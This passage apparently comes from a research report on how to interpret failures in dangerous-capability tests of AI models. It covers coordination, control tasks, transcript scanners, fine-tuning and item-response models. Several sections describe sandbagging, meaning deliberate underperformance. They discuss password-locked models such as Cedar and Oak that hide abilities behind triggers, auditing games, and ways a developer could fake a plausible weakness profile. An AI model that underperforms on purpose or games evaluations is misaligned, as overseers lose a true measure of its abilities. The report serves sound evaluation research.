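Another agent that was given the full description and the pair's incompatible code raised the score back to 89%. That agent may simply have rewritten the code, much as the Incalmo toolkit did some of the work for models on hacking tasks. The experiment also made clashes likely by telling one agent to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries.

Human pairs did well without an imposed lead or task list, so models seem to lack some coordination skill. But an outsider can make up for much of this without retraining the model, so a low score from an unorganised pair is poor evidence of what an organised team could do.

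### Chimpanzees that compete for food

Animal researchers found that a cooperative setting can hide what an individual understands. In 1996, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees usually preferred a person facing them to one with her back turned, but they begged about equally from a person with a bucket over her head and one without. They seemed not to understand what others can see.

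In 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested chimpanzees in a competition instead. They placed two pieces of food between a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. Subordinates preferred the hidden piece, as if they knew their rival could not see it. The review *Gaze following* mentions a possible reason for the earlier failures. Chimpanzees compete for food and rarely tell each other where it is, so a helpful partner may make little sense to them.

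If so, cooperation was a task demand. However, the two experiments differ in other ways, including whether the other individual was a human or a chimpanzee. *Japanese Macaques’ (Macaca fuscata) sensitivity to human gaze and visual perspective* describes studies in which chimpanzees did distinguish open from closed eyes when researchers measured their spontaneous begging and calls around people. Tests that relied on trained gestures may therefore have missed some of this ability.

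Researchers also dispute what the competitive test measures. A subordinate could learn to avoid food that a dominant has faced without understanding what seeing is. According to *Vicarious representation*, other researchers challenged the original result, but later experiments with better controls reproduced it. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a test of one simpler explanation, that chimpanzees avoid any food a rival has seen. A chimpanzee and a competitor took turns choosing from three buckets. When the competitor had already chosen, chimpanzees avoided the food it had seen being hidden, which it had probably taken.

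This makes a simple aversion unlikely, but it does not settle whether chimpanzees think about what others see or only predict their behaviour well. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Call and Tomasello's conclusion that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, but probably do not understand false beliefs. Changing the social setting revealed an ability that had not shown up in the begging experiments, and researchers began to argue about what that ability was.

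### When coordination is the ability being tested

For many threats, coordination is only a task demand. Someone who wants to break into a company's network can use one agent, run several in turn, or adopt a team structure that others have published. A test that makes two isolated agents divide the attack adds a difficulty that this attacker could avoid. Evaluators should at least also give the same job to a single agent and to a team with a lead agent and shared notes.

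When a threat model requires coordination, coordination is the ability being tested. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether many copies of a model could together run a large operation, such as a long campaign against linked systems whose defenders keep responding. One agent might be too slow, or unable to keep track of the whole operation. Success by single agents on separate pieces would then overstate the danger, because the attackers also have to combine the pieces.

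A large group of agents does not always need to coordinate. If a thousand copies of an agent each attack a different company, they hardly need to communicate, so the success rate of one agent may predict their results fairly well, but if they all work inside one company's network, they could get in each other's way.

The threat model also determines how much structure a test should supply. If a human organiser would direct the agents, evaluators can fairly give them roles and a task list. If the concern is that copies could act together without human direction, dividing up the work is part of the ability being tested, and supplying roles and a task list could produce a false positive.

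There is little direct evidence on how much coordination lowers scores in dangerous-capability tests. The Last Ones simulates an attack but gives all of it to one agent. *CooperBench* and the maze and puzzle studies used harmless tasks, so the size of the loss they found may not carry over to hacking. The loss could be larger there, because one careless agent could alert the defenders and end the attack for all of them. It could also be smaller, because attacking agents can often check a partner's claim, while the paired agents in *CooperBench* had to take it on trust.

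## Finding the cause of a failure by experiment

When a model fails a dangerous-capability test, evaluators can run further experiments to find out whether it lacked the ability, could not cope with some other demand of the task, or did not try. No single method rules out every alternative explanation.

### Changing one demand at a time

The simplest experiment runs the same model on the same tasks twice, removing one demand the second time and keeping everything else fixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if an evaluator gives an agent a memory but also changes its prompt and token budget, the rise in its score no longer measures the effect of memory. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) uses a strict version of this design. An agent attempts each web task once on a normal site and once with a single obstacle,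 while the instruction, starting state and definition of success stay the same.

Two demands call for four versions of the test. These scores are invented:

| | Ordinary interface | Simpler interface |
|---|---|---|
| No memory aid | 20% | 40% |
| Memory aid | 30% | 80% |

The *main effect* of an aid is the average of its effects with and without the other aid. The memory aid adds 10 points with the ordinary interface and 40 with the simpler one, so its main effect is 25 points. The simpler interface adds 20 points without the memory aid and 50 with it, so its main effect is 35 points. The *interaction* is the difference between an aid's two effects, which is 30 points for both aids.

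The memory aid alone raises the score from 20% to 30%, and the interface alone raises it to 40%. If the two demands act independently, their effects multiply, so the expected score with both aids is 20% × 1.5 × 2 = 60%. An evaluator who tried each aid only on its own might add the gains instead and expect 50%. A score of 80% suggests that the demands are not independent. Perhaps the agent could not read its own notes properly through the ordinary interface.

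Small samples can easily hide such a pattern. With 100 independent attempts per cell, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 13 to 47 points. With 20 attempts per cell, it runs from about −8 to 68, which is consistent with no interaction.

Many published comparisons instead add aids in a fixed order. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of a simulated household robot, started GPT-5.6 Sol with a minimal interface and added three aids in turn. With the minimal interface, the model often wrote the robot's reply as ordinary text instead of using the tool for speaking. Success rose from 46.2% to 67.0% with a better set of tools, to 77.4% with memory retrieval, and to 79.5% with better context management. But the gain measured for each aid depends on when it is added. In the invented example, the memory aid adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. Removing parts from a complete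 system has the same weakness. *Harness^2* (2026), which did this with an agent's prompts and skills, warns that its results do not show that the effects can be added together.

An aid can also have opposite effects in different scaffolds. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B a memory of earlier attempts at competition mathematics. The memory raised the model's score in the OpenCode scaffold and lowered it in two others. In all three, the model with memory did worse than it did with no scaffold at all. The result of adding or removing an aid therefore applies only to the set-up tested.

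The result of an experiment can also depend on the choice of score. When Zhou and colleagues removed the tools from another model, Kimi K2.6, its correct attempts rose from 104 to 116 out of 120, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 30 to 29. Someone who needs reliable answers would prefer the version without tools, but an attacker who needs only one success might not.

Testing every combination of demands soon requires many versions of a task, because each added demand doubles the number. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools for writing computer-checkable mathematics. Testing five demands this way would take 32 versions. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a pilot study first, which can help narrow the list of demands to test. It also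 recommends reporting changes that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat them.

### Running a harmless control task

A *control task* keeps the demands of the original test but leaves out the dangerous content. Suppose a hacking test requires an agent to issue 200 commands, keep track of several passwords and submit a hidden piece of text in a set format. The control could use the same network, number of steps and format, but supply working passwords so the agent doesn't need to find a security weakness.

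If the model passes the control 50% of the time and the hacking test 5% of the time, the product model gives an estimate of about 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, for its target ability. If it passes the control only 5% of the time, even a perfect hacker with the same difficulties would score about 5% on the hacking test, so we can learn almost nothing about the model's target ability from its failure on that test.

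This reasoning depends on how well the two tasks match. A harmless 200-step task may need less planning than a 200-step attack, in which case a pass on the control would wrongly rule out the task's demands as the cause of the failure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) discusses the related problem of choosing safe tasks to stand in for dangerous ones. It proposes measuring how similar tasks are along several dimensions, then checking that performance on the safe task predicts performance on similar tasks. It gives the example of requiring the prediction to explain more than a quarter of the variation in new data, which would still leave a lot of room for error on any one task.

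Controls can also test for sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model the same harmless questions twice, once plainly and once with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Each question requires the same knowledge, memory and answer format both times, so task demands cannot easily explain a lower score with the note. The plain version also measures what the model can do, a baseline that evaluators usually lack for dangerous abilities. If the note does not lower the score, however, the model may have recognized that the questions were harmless.

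### Checking that the aid does not supply the ability

A model may succeed with an aid because the aid removed an incidental demand or because the aid did the hard part of the task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from translation. A model that translates French words after a prompt tells it to act as a professional translator already had the ability, but if the prompt includes a French–English dictionary, success is little evidence of what the model knew.

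Evaluators can check whether an aid supplies the ability being tested by giving the same aid to a much weaker model that they have good reason to think lacks that ability. Suppose the aid raises the stronger model's score from 20% to 80%. If the weaker model's score rises only from 2% to 5%, the aid alone is not enough to do the task. If it rises to 75%, the aid probably supplies most of what the test was meant to measure. Small models using the Incalmo toolkit attacked networks almost as well as large ones, which is a warning that the toolkit may supply much of the ability being tested.

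The check can miss a hint that gives away only part of the solution. Naming the right vulnerability, for example, may not help a weak model but may let a stronger one skip the hardest step. The check is therefore better at showing that an aid does too much than at showing that it doesn't. Evaluators also need to confirm that the second model is weaker at the task in question, because a model that is weaker overall may still be better at that task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won or drew 97% of its games of tic-tac-toe, more than some much larger models.

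### Reading transcripts

A *transcript* is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. Reading a few is often the quickest way to learn which demand to change.

The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from hacking tests in 2025. Nine models from two developers had each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. Researchers read a sample of failures by hand, then used searches and another AI model to measure how common the problems they found were. The post labels the developers A and B and numbers each one's models from oldest to newest.

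| Problem | Models | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Refused outright | B4 | About 30% of transcripts |
| Refused outright | B5 | 10% of transcripts |
| Triggered a usage-policy warning | B5 | 31% of transcripts |
| Said the task was impossible, or asked the user for help | B1, B2, B3 | 20–60% of messages on a sample of unsolved tasks |
| Wrote a message without using a tool | B1, B2, B3 | More than 25% of messages |

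B4 typically refused by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring software recorded these apologies as wrong answers. The institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

The messages without tool calls were a scaffold problem as well as a model problem, because each one triggered an automatic prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the context window. Other failures looked more like poor problem-solving. B1 repeated the same commands, A4 kept switching between approaches, and B2 and B3 became long-winded and incoherent.

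These counts do not show how many more tasks the models would have solved without the problems. A model may stop trying because it has run out of ideas, so the lack of effort can be a result of failure rather than its cause. To find out, evaluators have to fix the problem and run the test again.

#### Automated reading

Researchers now use AI models called *scanners* to search transcripts for particular problems. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the British and American government institutes and METR, describe how to build one. They recommend reading transcripts by hand before deciding what to look for, and checking the scanner against human labels before using its results.

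Their example is a scanner for refusals in hacking tests. Because a keyword search had missed many refusals, the scanner sorts each transcript into one of four groups: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the model avoids the task, and a persistent refusal. It chose the right group for 99% of the 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled.

That figure depends on the definitions. If a model abandoned a task as unsolvable, Dubois and colleagues counted that as an indirect refusal. Some of those models may have lacked the ability to do the task, and we can't tell how many from the scanner's accuracy.

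Partial refusals matter because a model that first declines may later comply. In the security tests described in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the software ends an attempt at the first refusal it detects, so evaluators cannot learn whether the model would have gone on to succeed. On one of these tests, Cybench, a refused attempt counts as a failure.

Scanners are much less reliable for other problems. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for four flaws and compared them with human reviewers. Broken tools and unclear answer formats can cause false negatives, while leaked answers and easy guesses can cause false positives.

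| Flaw | Share found by GPT-5.4 | Share found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy guesses | 93% | 44% |
| Leaked answers | 70% | 42% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% |

GPT-5.4 found most of the broken tools, but judging by its scores, only about one in six of its warnings was correct. Commands fail frequently in long tasks, and the scanner often failed to distinguish the failures the designers had intended from real faults, so human reviewers still had to check the warnings. The scanners did find real faults, such as a test that accepted "blue" as the colour of a line on a graph but marked "light blue" wrong.

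Mohl and colleagues also worked out how many clean transcripts evaluators need before they can rule out a common flaw. Suppose a flaw affects 5% of transcripts and a human reviewer notices it 80% of the time. The chance of reading 75 transcripts and noticing nothing is:

(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵ ≈ 0.047

If 75 transcripts show no sign of the flaw, evaluators can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 5% of transcripts. With a scanner that catches only half of the cases, they would need about 120 clean transcripts to be equally confident.

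### Training on a few successful examples

If prompts and better tools do not help, evaluators can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A rapid improvement suggests that the model already had the ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this idea on *password-locked models*, which they had trained to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

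Training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. Poor examples recovered less, however many the researchers used. Training on one recognisable group of problems also restored performance on others, which suggests the model had not just memorised the examples.

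In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues used a method called circuit-breaking to strengthen the locks that hid a model's ability. Prompting could still recover the ability on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have recorded a false negative on the programming task.

#### Revealing an ability or teaching it

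Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that a higher score after training does not distinguish the two. They propose measuring how much information the model took in from the examples. The *loss* on an example is the number of bits of surprise at the correct answer, or −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. For n training examples:

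information absorbed = sum over the n examples of (loss just before training on the example − average loss of the final model on new examples)

Two models might both start with a loss of 3 bits per example and end at 0.5. The first has a loss of 3 bits on each of four examples before dropping to 0.5, so it absorbs 4 × (3 − 0.5) = 10 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with a loss that averages 1.25 bits above its final value, so it absorbs 1,250 bits. Their final scores may be the same, but it is much more plausible that training revealed an existing ability in the first model and taught the second a new one.

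No fixed number of bits separates the two cases. Donoway and colleagues use simplified models to show that one example can sometimes reveal an entire rule, and that learning the answer format causes a quick early gain of its own. In Taylor and colleagues' tic-tac-toe experiment, most models won or drew nearly every time after training on one successful game. The opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the moves they had seen.

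The weaker-model check helps here as well. If a weak model improves as much from the same examples, the training probably taught the task or its format. Evaluators also need permission to train the model and must keep the training examples separate from the test questions. For some open-ended research tasks, nobody may be able to write a good example.

For models that anyone can download, whether examples reveal a dangerous capability or teach it may matter less than the resources an attacker needs. If 50 examples make a model dangerous, an attacker who has them can use them in either case.

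### Telling sandbagging from task demands

In principle, the different causes of failure should leave different patterns:

| Cause | Harmless control task | Remove the demand | Train on a few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Passes | Little change | Slow improvement, if any |
| Task demand | Fails | Large improvement | Often a quick improvement |
| Sandbagging | Passes | Little change | Quick improvement |

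Taylor and colleagues showed how a model can deviate from these patterns. One team prepared five models and password-locked two of them, and another team had to identify the locked ones.

A model called Cedar imitated a weaker model on many kinds of task, so it would also do badly on harmless controls, just as a model held back by a task demand would. Another model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. Its password was an indentation of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the description of its tools. An evaluator who changed only the indentation would have seen Oak's score rise by 13 points, and could reasonably have blamed the format for the low score.

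In the first phase, the testers read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They judged only Cedar safe to release and suspected all three honest models. One of the honest models was a copy of the small Llama model they were using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. They suspected it because they expected a model of that size to do better.

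Prompting was misleading because honest models sometimes improved more than Cedar, even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. Measurements of internal activity identified Cedar but also gave false alarms when other models used double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which such measurements varied from model to model and did not carry over well to other kinds of deception.

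Once the testers could train the models, training on one correct example per task revealed that Cedar was sandbagging. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, and only two of their five classifications were correct. Later analysis showed that one example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, far more than the 13 points lost to sandbagging. The extra gain suggests that training did more than undo the sandbagging. A model that was not sandbagging also gained 10 points on science questions, so a quick improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

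Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no behavioural test can distinguish a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one from a model that really is weaker. Evaluators who conclude from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that it is cooperating.

Developers can often act without settling the cause. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on examples of the test itself to remove any sandbagging, even when nobody has detected it. If the score rises, a developer can base its safeguards on the higher figure, whether the format or sandbagging had kept the earlier score low. But the training may have taught the model the ability, in which case the safeguards would be stricter than necessary. Training could also fail to reveal an ability. The researchers had built sandbagging into Cedar and Oak directly, and a model that developed sandbagging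 on its own might perform well during training and then underperform again afterwards.

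## Statistical models that separate ability from task demands

In the experiments described so far, researchers remove a demand and run the test again. Evaluators can also estimate several abilities at once from ordinary results, if they know what each task demands and the agent has attempted many tasks. An agent that reaches visible food behind a wall but never reaches hidden food probably has a problem other than navigation. A statistical model can combine thousands of comparisons like this one.

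### One ability and one demand

The simplest model gives each agent one number for ability and each task one number for demand, on the same scale. The chance of success is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − demand)))

An agent whose ability equals a task's demand succeeds half the time. It succeeds 95% of the time if its ability is three units higher, and 5% of the time if its ability is three units lower. This is the Rasch model, part of *item response theory*, a family of methods psychologists developed for scoring exams.

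*CWE-bench* (2026) fits this model to 11 AI agents that each attempted 250 security tasks four times. The predicted success rates for the task of median difficulty come from the study, and the other figures follow from the formula.

| Agents | Ability minus median difficulty | Success on median task | Success on a task two units harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 1.2 | 77% | 31% |
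| Middle two | 0.4 | 61% | 17% |
| Remaining five | −0.3 | 42% | 9% |

To allow for guessing on four-option questions, Jin and colleagues use a curve that levels off at 25% instead of zero.

A hacking task with a subtle vulnerability and one with a strict answer format can have the same difficulty estimate, so the estimate alone doesn't explain why a task is hard. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that the difficulty estimate may partly reflect strict marking or an infeasible task, and that the ability estimate may partly reflect the quality of the scaffold and tools. The paper's model still fitted the data well. Given one successful and one failed attempt chosen at random, it predicted a higher chance of success for the successful one 94% of the time. A good fit is not evidence that the ability estimate measures only ability.

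A simpler statistical model may be enough to rank agents, but explaining a failure requires more than one number. *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on software vulnerabilities, found that rankings were fairly stable across simpler and richer versions of the model.

### Several demands

When a task makes several demands, each has a *margin*, the agent's ability minus the level the task requires. Suppose an agent's hacking skill is three units above what a task requires and its memory is three units below. In a *compensatory* model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The average margin is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%. In a *non-compensatory* model, the agent has to meet every demand. It has a 95% chance of meeting the skill demand and a 5% chance of meeting the memory demand. Multiplying these, as in the product model, gives a predicted success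 rate of about 5%.

If the agent fails nearly every task of this kind, an evaluator using the compensatory model must lower their estimate of its abilities overall. The non-compensatory model lets the evaluator attribute the failures to memory and keep a high estimate of hacking skill. The right model depends on the task. The compensatory model suits tasks where planning well may reduce how much the agent needs to remember, but if the agent cannot enter a command, the non-compensatory model is the better fit because no amount of knowledge will help.

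Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use a formula that covers the range between averaging the margins and counting only the weakest:

combined margin = −(1 ÷ τ) × ln(average of exp(−τ × margin))

The result is the ordinary average when τ is close to zero and approaches the lowest margin as τ grows. With τ = 1, the agent in the example has a combined margin of −2.3 and a predicted success rate of 9%.

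### Measurement layouts

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for estimating such abilities from one agent's results. The method uses a *measurement layout*, a network of formulas that links two sets of quantities to the chance of success. The first set contains known features of the task, such as the distance to the food. The second is the agent's unknown profile, which consists of its abilities, its biases (such as a tendency to turn right) and a noise level for unexplained variation.

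The researchers start with few assumptions about the profile and use Bayes' rule to find which profiles make the observed results likely. They can then use the estimated profile to predict results on new tasks. A measurement layout needs only the results of the agent being tested, whereas the estimates in ordinary item response theory depend on which other agents took the test.

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 entrants in a competition held in the Animal-AI laboratory, using 69 simple tasks. They estimated navigation ability from how success fell as the food got farther away, and visual ability from how it fell as the food got smaller. An agent needs both abilities to succeed, so the layout multiplied the chances of success for each. The entrants AirbrainNM and Juohmaru both succeeded on 54% of tasks, but AirbrainNM seemed to see better and Juohmaru to navigate better.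 With so few tasks, though, the margins of error were about as large as the differences between the two entrants.

#### Thirty agents with known abilities

The researchers could not check these estimates directly because nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so they split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents, gave each a profile and simulated its results on 2,188 Animal-AI tasks. The other built a layout and tried to recover the profiles without seeing them.

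The tasks came from a set of object-permanence tests. In one kind, food drops behind one of three barriers, and the agent has to choose a ramp that it cannot climb back up. In another, the food falls into one of up to 12 holes. In a third, it rolls away, the lights go out, and it ends up behind a barrier. Control tasks used similar ramps, platforms and lava but kept the food visible. The layout had this overall form, before an allowance for noise:

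P(success) = P(copes with hidden food) × P(navigates) × P(sees the food)

The first term was 1 when nothing hid the food, so failures on those tasks could lower only the estimates of navigation or vision. When something hid the food, the term was the product of two probabilities. One depended on memory and fell the longer the food stayed hidden. The other depended on object permanence and fell as the hiding time multiplied by the number of possible hiding places increased.

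Two of the invented agents had similar success rates, 53% for Agent 6 and 50% for Agent 2, but the layout's estimates for them differed. It estimated that Agent 6 had almost perfect object permanence but only an 8% chance of getting past lava. It attributed nearly all of Agent 2's results to noise and left its abilities uncertain. Both conclusions were right, since Agent 6's only weakness was lava and Agent 2 succeeded at random half the time. An evaluator who tested Agent 6 only with hidden food surrounded by lava would have recorded a false negative for object permanence.

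The layout was less able to separate object permanence from memory. It detected Agent 17's poor memory, but it also lowered its estimate of the agent's object permanence to 28, compared with about 50 for agents without such a weakness. The researchers attribute this to their assumption that object permanence depends on memory. Longer hiding times also increased the demands on both abilities, which probably contributed.

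Overall, the second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did best with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, which are the cases where a simple test would give a false negative. The errors went in both directions:

- Two agents had no object permanence and simply went to where they had last seen the food. The team credited them with the ability. This strategy failed only on the tasks where the lights went out, and just 36 of those had hidden food.
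- Another agent had object permanence only in the three-barrier tasks. The layout did not record the type of task, so it treated failures elsewhere as evidence that the agent lacked the ability.

The typical error in the object-permanence estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 across all 30 agents but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. The method therefore works much better when the researchers have thought of the real cause of failure. The test was also easier than a real one because both teams knew the tasks and the general abilities they involved.

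The layouts also predicted results on tasks the researchers had held back. For the invented agents, the predictions were consistently more accurate than using each agent's overall success rate. For the competition entrants, they were more accurate for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, whose results varied more.

### Rating questions on eighteen scales

Researchers can measure the distances and hiding times in Animal-AI tasks, but questions for language models have no such quantities, so someone has to judge what each one demands. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rating scales and had GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

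Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Both can make a question harder without requiring more of any ability, as when a question combines ten easy sums. A separate measure records how easily a model could guess the answer.

The levels run from 0 to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question at each step up. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is rated higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions, and answered 62% of them correctly. With many more copies of the level 5 questions, its accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would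 still have been 4.3.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models to predict, from the ratings alone, whether the model would answer each question correctly. They compared these programs with a small language model they trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. Each score below is the chance that a method gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it answered incorrectly, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores are averaged across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

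| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From the question text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings gave better predictions on unfamiliar material, and the predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates. But prediction accuracy fell most for reasoning models. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, perhaps because there were too few very hard questions. A dangerous-capability test of a new model is likely to be both unfamiliar and hard, so the predictions may be least reliable on the tests for which evaluators most need them. The program did not use the ability estimates, so its success is better evidence for the ratings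 than for the ability profiles.

In a later note, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed these scales. The original questions were all text and included no long tasks for agents.

Prunty and colleagues applied measurement layouts to six newer models from Google and OpenAI, using about 19,500 questions. All six were strong in language and factual knowledge and weak in reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest planning estimate, 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best model. The study concerned choosing AI systems for workplace tasks, not dangerous capabilities. In work on security tasks and weapons knowledge, *CWE-bench* and Jin and colleagues still give each task a single difficulty value, so they cannot separate memory demands from skill demands.

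### When two demands rise together

Long hacking tasks usually require more skill and more memory than short ones. If the two demands always rise together, evaluators cannot tell from the results which ability an agent lacks, no matter how many tasks it attempts.

Suppose Agent X has a hacking skill of 4 and a memory of 1, while Agent Y has a skill of 1 and a memory of 4. An agent succeeds only if it meets both the skill and the memory demands of a task, so its chance of success is the product of two logistic functions. On the first three tasks below, the difficulty and the memory load are equal.

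| Difficulty | Memory load | Agent X succeeds | Agent Y succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 0 | 53% | 12% |

The agents have identical success rates on the first three tasks because swapping skill and memory does not change their product. Adding more tasks like these would not distinguish the agents. A Bayesian model would still produce an estimate, but any preference for one explanation over the other would come from the evaluator's initial assumptions. The difference matters because X, unlike Y, could become a capable hacker as soon as someone gave it a good way to keep notes.

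The last task is difficult but needs little memory, and it distinguishes the two agents. If each agent attempted ten such tasks, rating those with four or more successes as highly skilled would classify X correctly about 88% of the time and Y about 98%.

A compensatory model that adds the margins needs even more varied tasks, because its prediction depends only on the sum of skill and memory. X and Y would look the same on all four tasks, and only tasks that do not use one of the abilities at all could separate them. Prunty and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated agents with known abilities. With fully compensatory averaging, the correlation between true and estimated ability was 0.89 for object permanence, which 36% of the questions required, but only 0.61 for combining and managing information, which every question required. Moving towards the weakest-demand rule raised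 the 0.61 to 0.83, but the simulated agents also followed that rule, so this does not show that real models follow it.

In real test collections, demands usually overlap without matching exactly. Prunty and colleagues had to merge 16 capabilities into eight because questions that required one tended to require others. Merging avoids false precision, but evaluators can no longer measure the merged abilities separately.

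Their simulations also showed that a model's overall ability can be hard to estimate. The formula includes a constant for the general ease of the test, and raising every ability has the same effect as raising that constant. When each simulated agent had its own constant, the method recovered the agents' relative strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92) but their overall level poorly (0.12). Using one constant for all agents raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98. Overall level matters most for a safety decision, so comparing several models on the same tasks is still useful.

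### Wrong ratings and human scales

If a task needs more memory than its rating suggests, the statistical model will attribute some of the resulting failures to a lack of another ability. Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against a consensus of five human raters, all co-authors. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. However, people and a language model can agree on a rating and both be wrong about what makes a question hard for a machine.

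Prunty and colleagues compared ratings from two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, and dropped two scales because the ratings hardly correlated. One scale covered attention and self-control, and the other covered prospective memory (remembering to do something later). An agent needs both in a long attack, so the abilities that are hardest to rate may be among the most important for explaining its failures.

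The levels also reflect what people find difficult. Almost anyone can copy a row of identical letters, but o4-mini sometimes dropped one in the Checkers Jumping puzzle. That step would have a low demand on a human scale, so a statistical model might attribute the failure to poor planning. Zhou and colleagues left out some human concepts, such as working memory, because they considered them uninformative for AI systems. Prunty and colleagues included working memory. They say their method depends only on the order and spacing of the levels, not on a match with human ability, but even the order could differ for machines.

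Ability estimates also depend on the formula. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if the formula weights some questions more than others. Evaluators can check whether their conclusion holds when they switch from a compensatory to a non-compensatory statistical model.

These methods, like other behavioural tests, assume that the model performs as well as it can. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use the published scales to choose which questions a model should fail, giving it a believable pattern of weaknesses.

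## Designing tests whose low scores can be trusted

Working out why a model failed can take many experiments, and even then some causes are hard to tell apart. Evaluators can avoid some of this work by deliberately choosing which demands a test makes. The main objection to removing demands is that a test exaggerates the danger if it leaves out difficulties a real attacker would face.

Suppose a model produces a workable laboratory plan 60% of the time, and a novice working alone can carry out such a plan 10% of the time. If the two are independent, the novice succeeds in 6% of attempts, while the model scores 60% on a test of the plan alone. A developer who restricted the model because of the 60% score might deny useful help to many biologists and gain little safety. But someone who hired a technician able to carry out 80% of such plans would succeed 48% of the time, and a test with novices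 would badly understate that danger.

### A rule drawn from the threat model

In many of these cases, evaluators can use the threat model to decide which demands to keep in a test. They should remove a demand if tools, money, helpers or the next model would remove it for the attacker, and keep it if the attacker could not easily remove it.

Which obstacles are easy to overcome depends on the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at getting the most from a model, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets weapons thresholds for two very different kinds of attacker. An example for CB-1 is someone with an undergraduate science degree, and an example for CB-2 is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Poor laboratory skill is an obstacle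 for many people at the CB-1 level, so a CB-1 test should keep that obstacle. A CB-2 test should remove it because the team already has skilled staff.

How long people will rely on the score also matters. The next model may handle a demand that today's model can't, and an attacker might use a newer model for a step that an older one does badly. Evaluators who want early warning, or who are deciding whether a model is safe to publish for download, should therefore also test without the demands that the next model will probably handle.

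| Demand | Remove it if | Keep it if |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The attacker can give the agent a file for notes | The notes would have to include the plan of attack |
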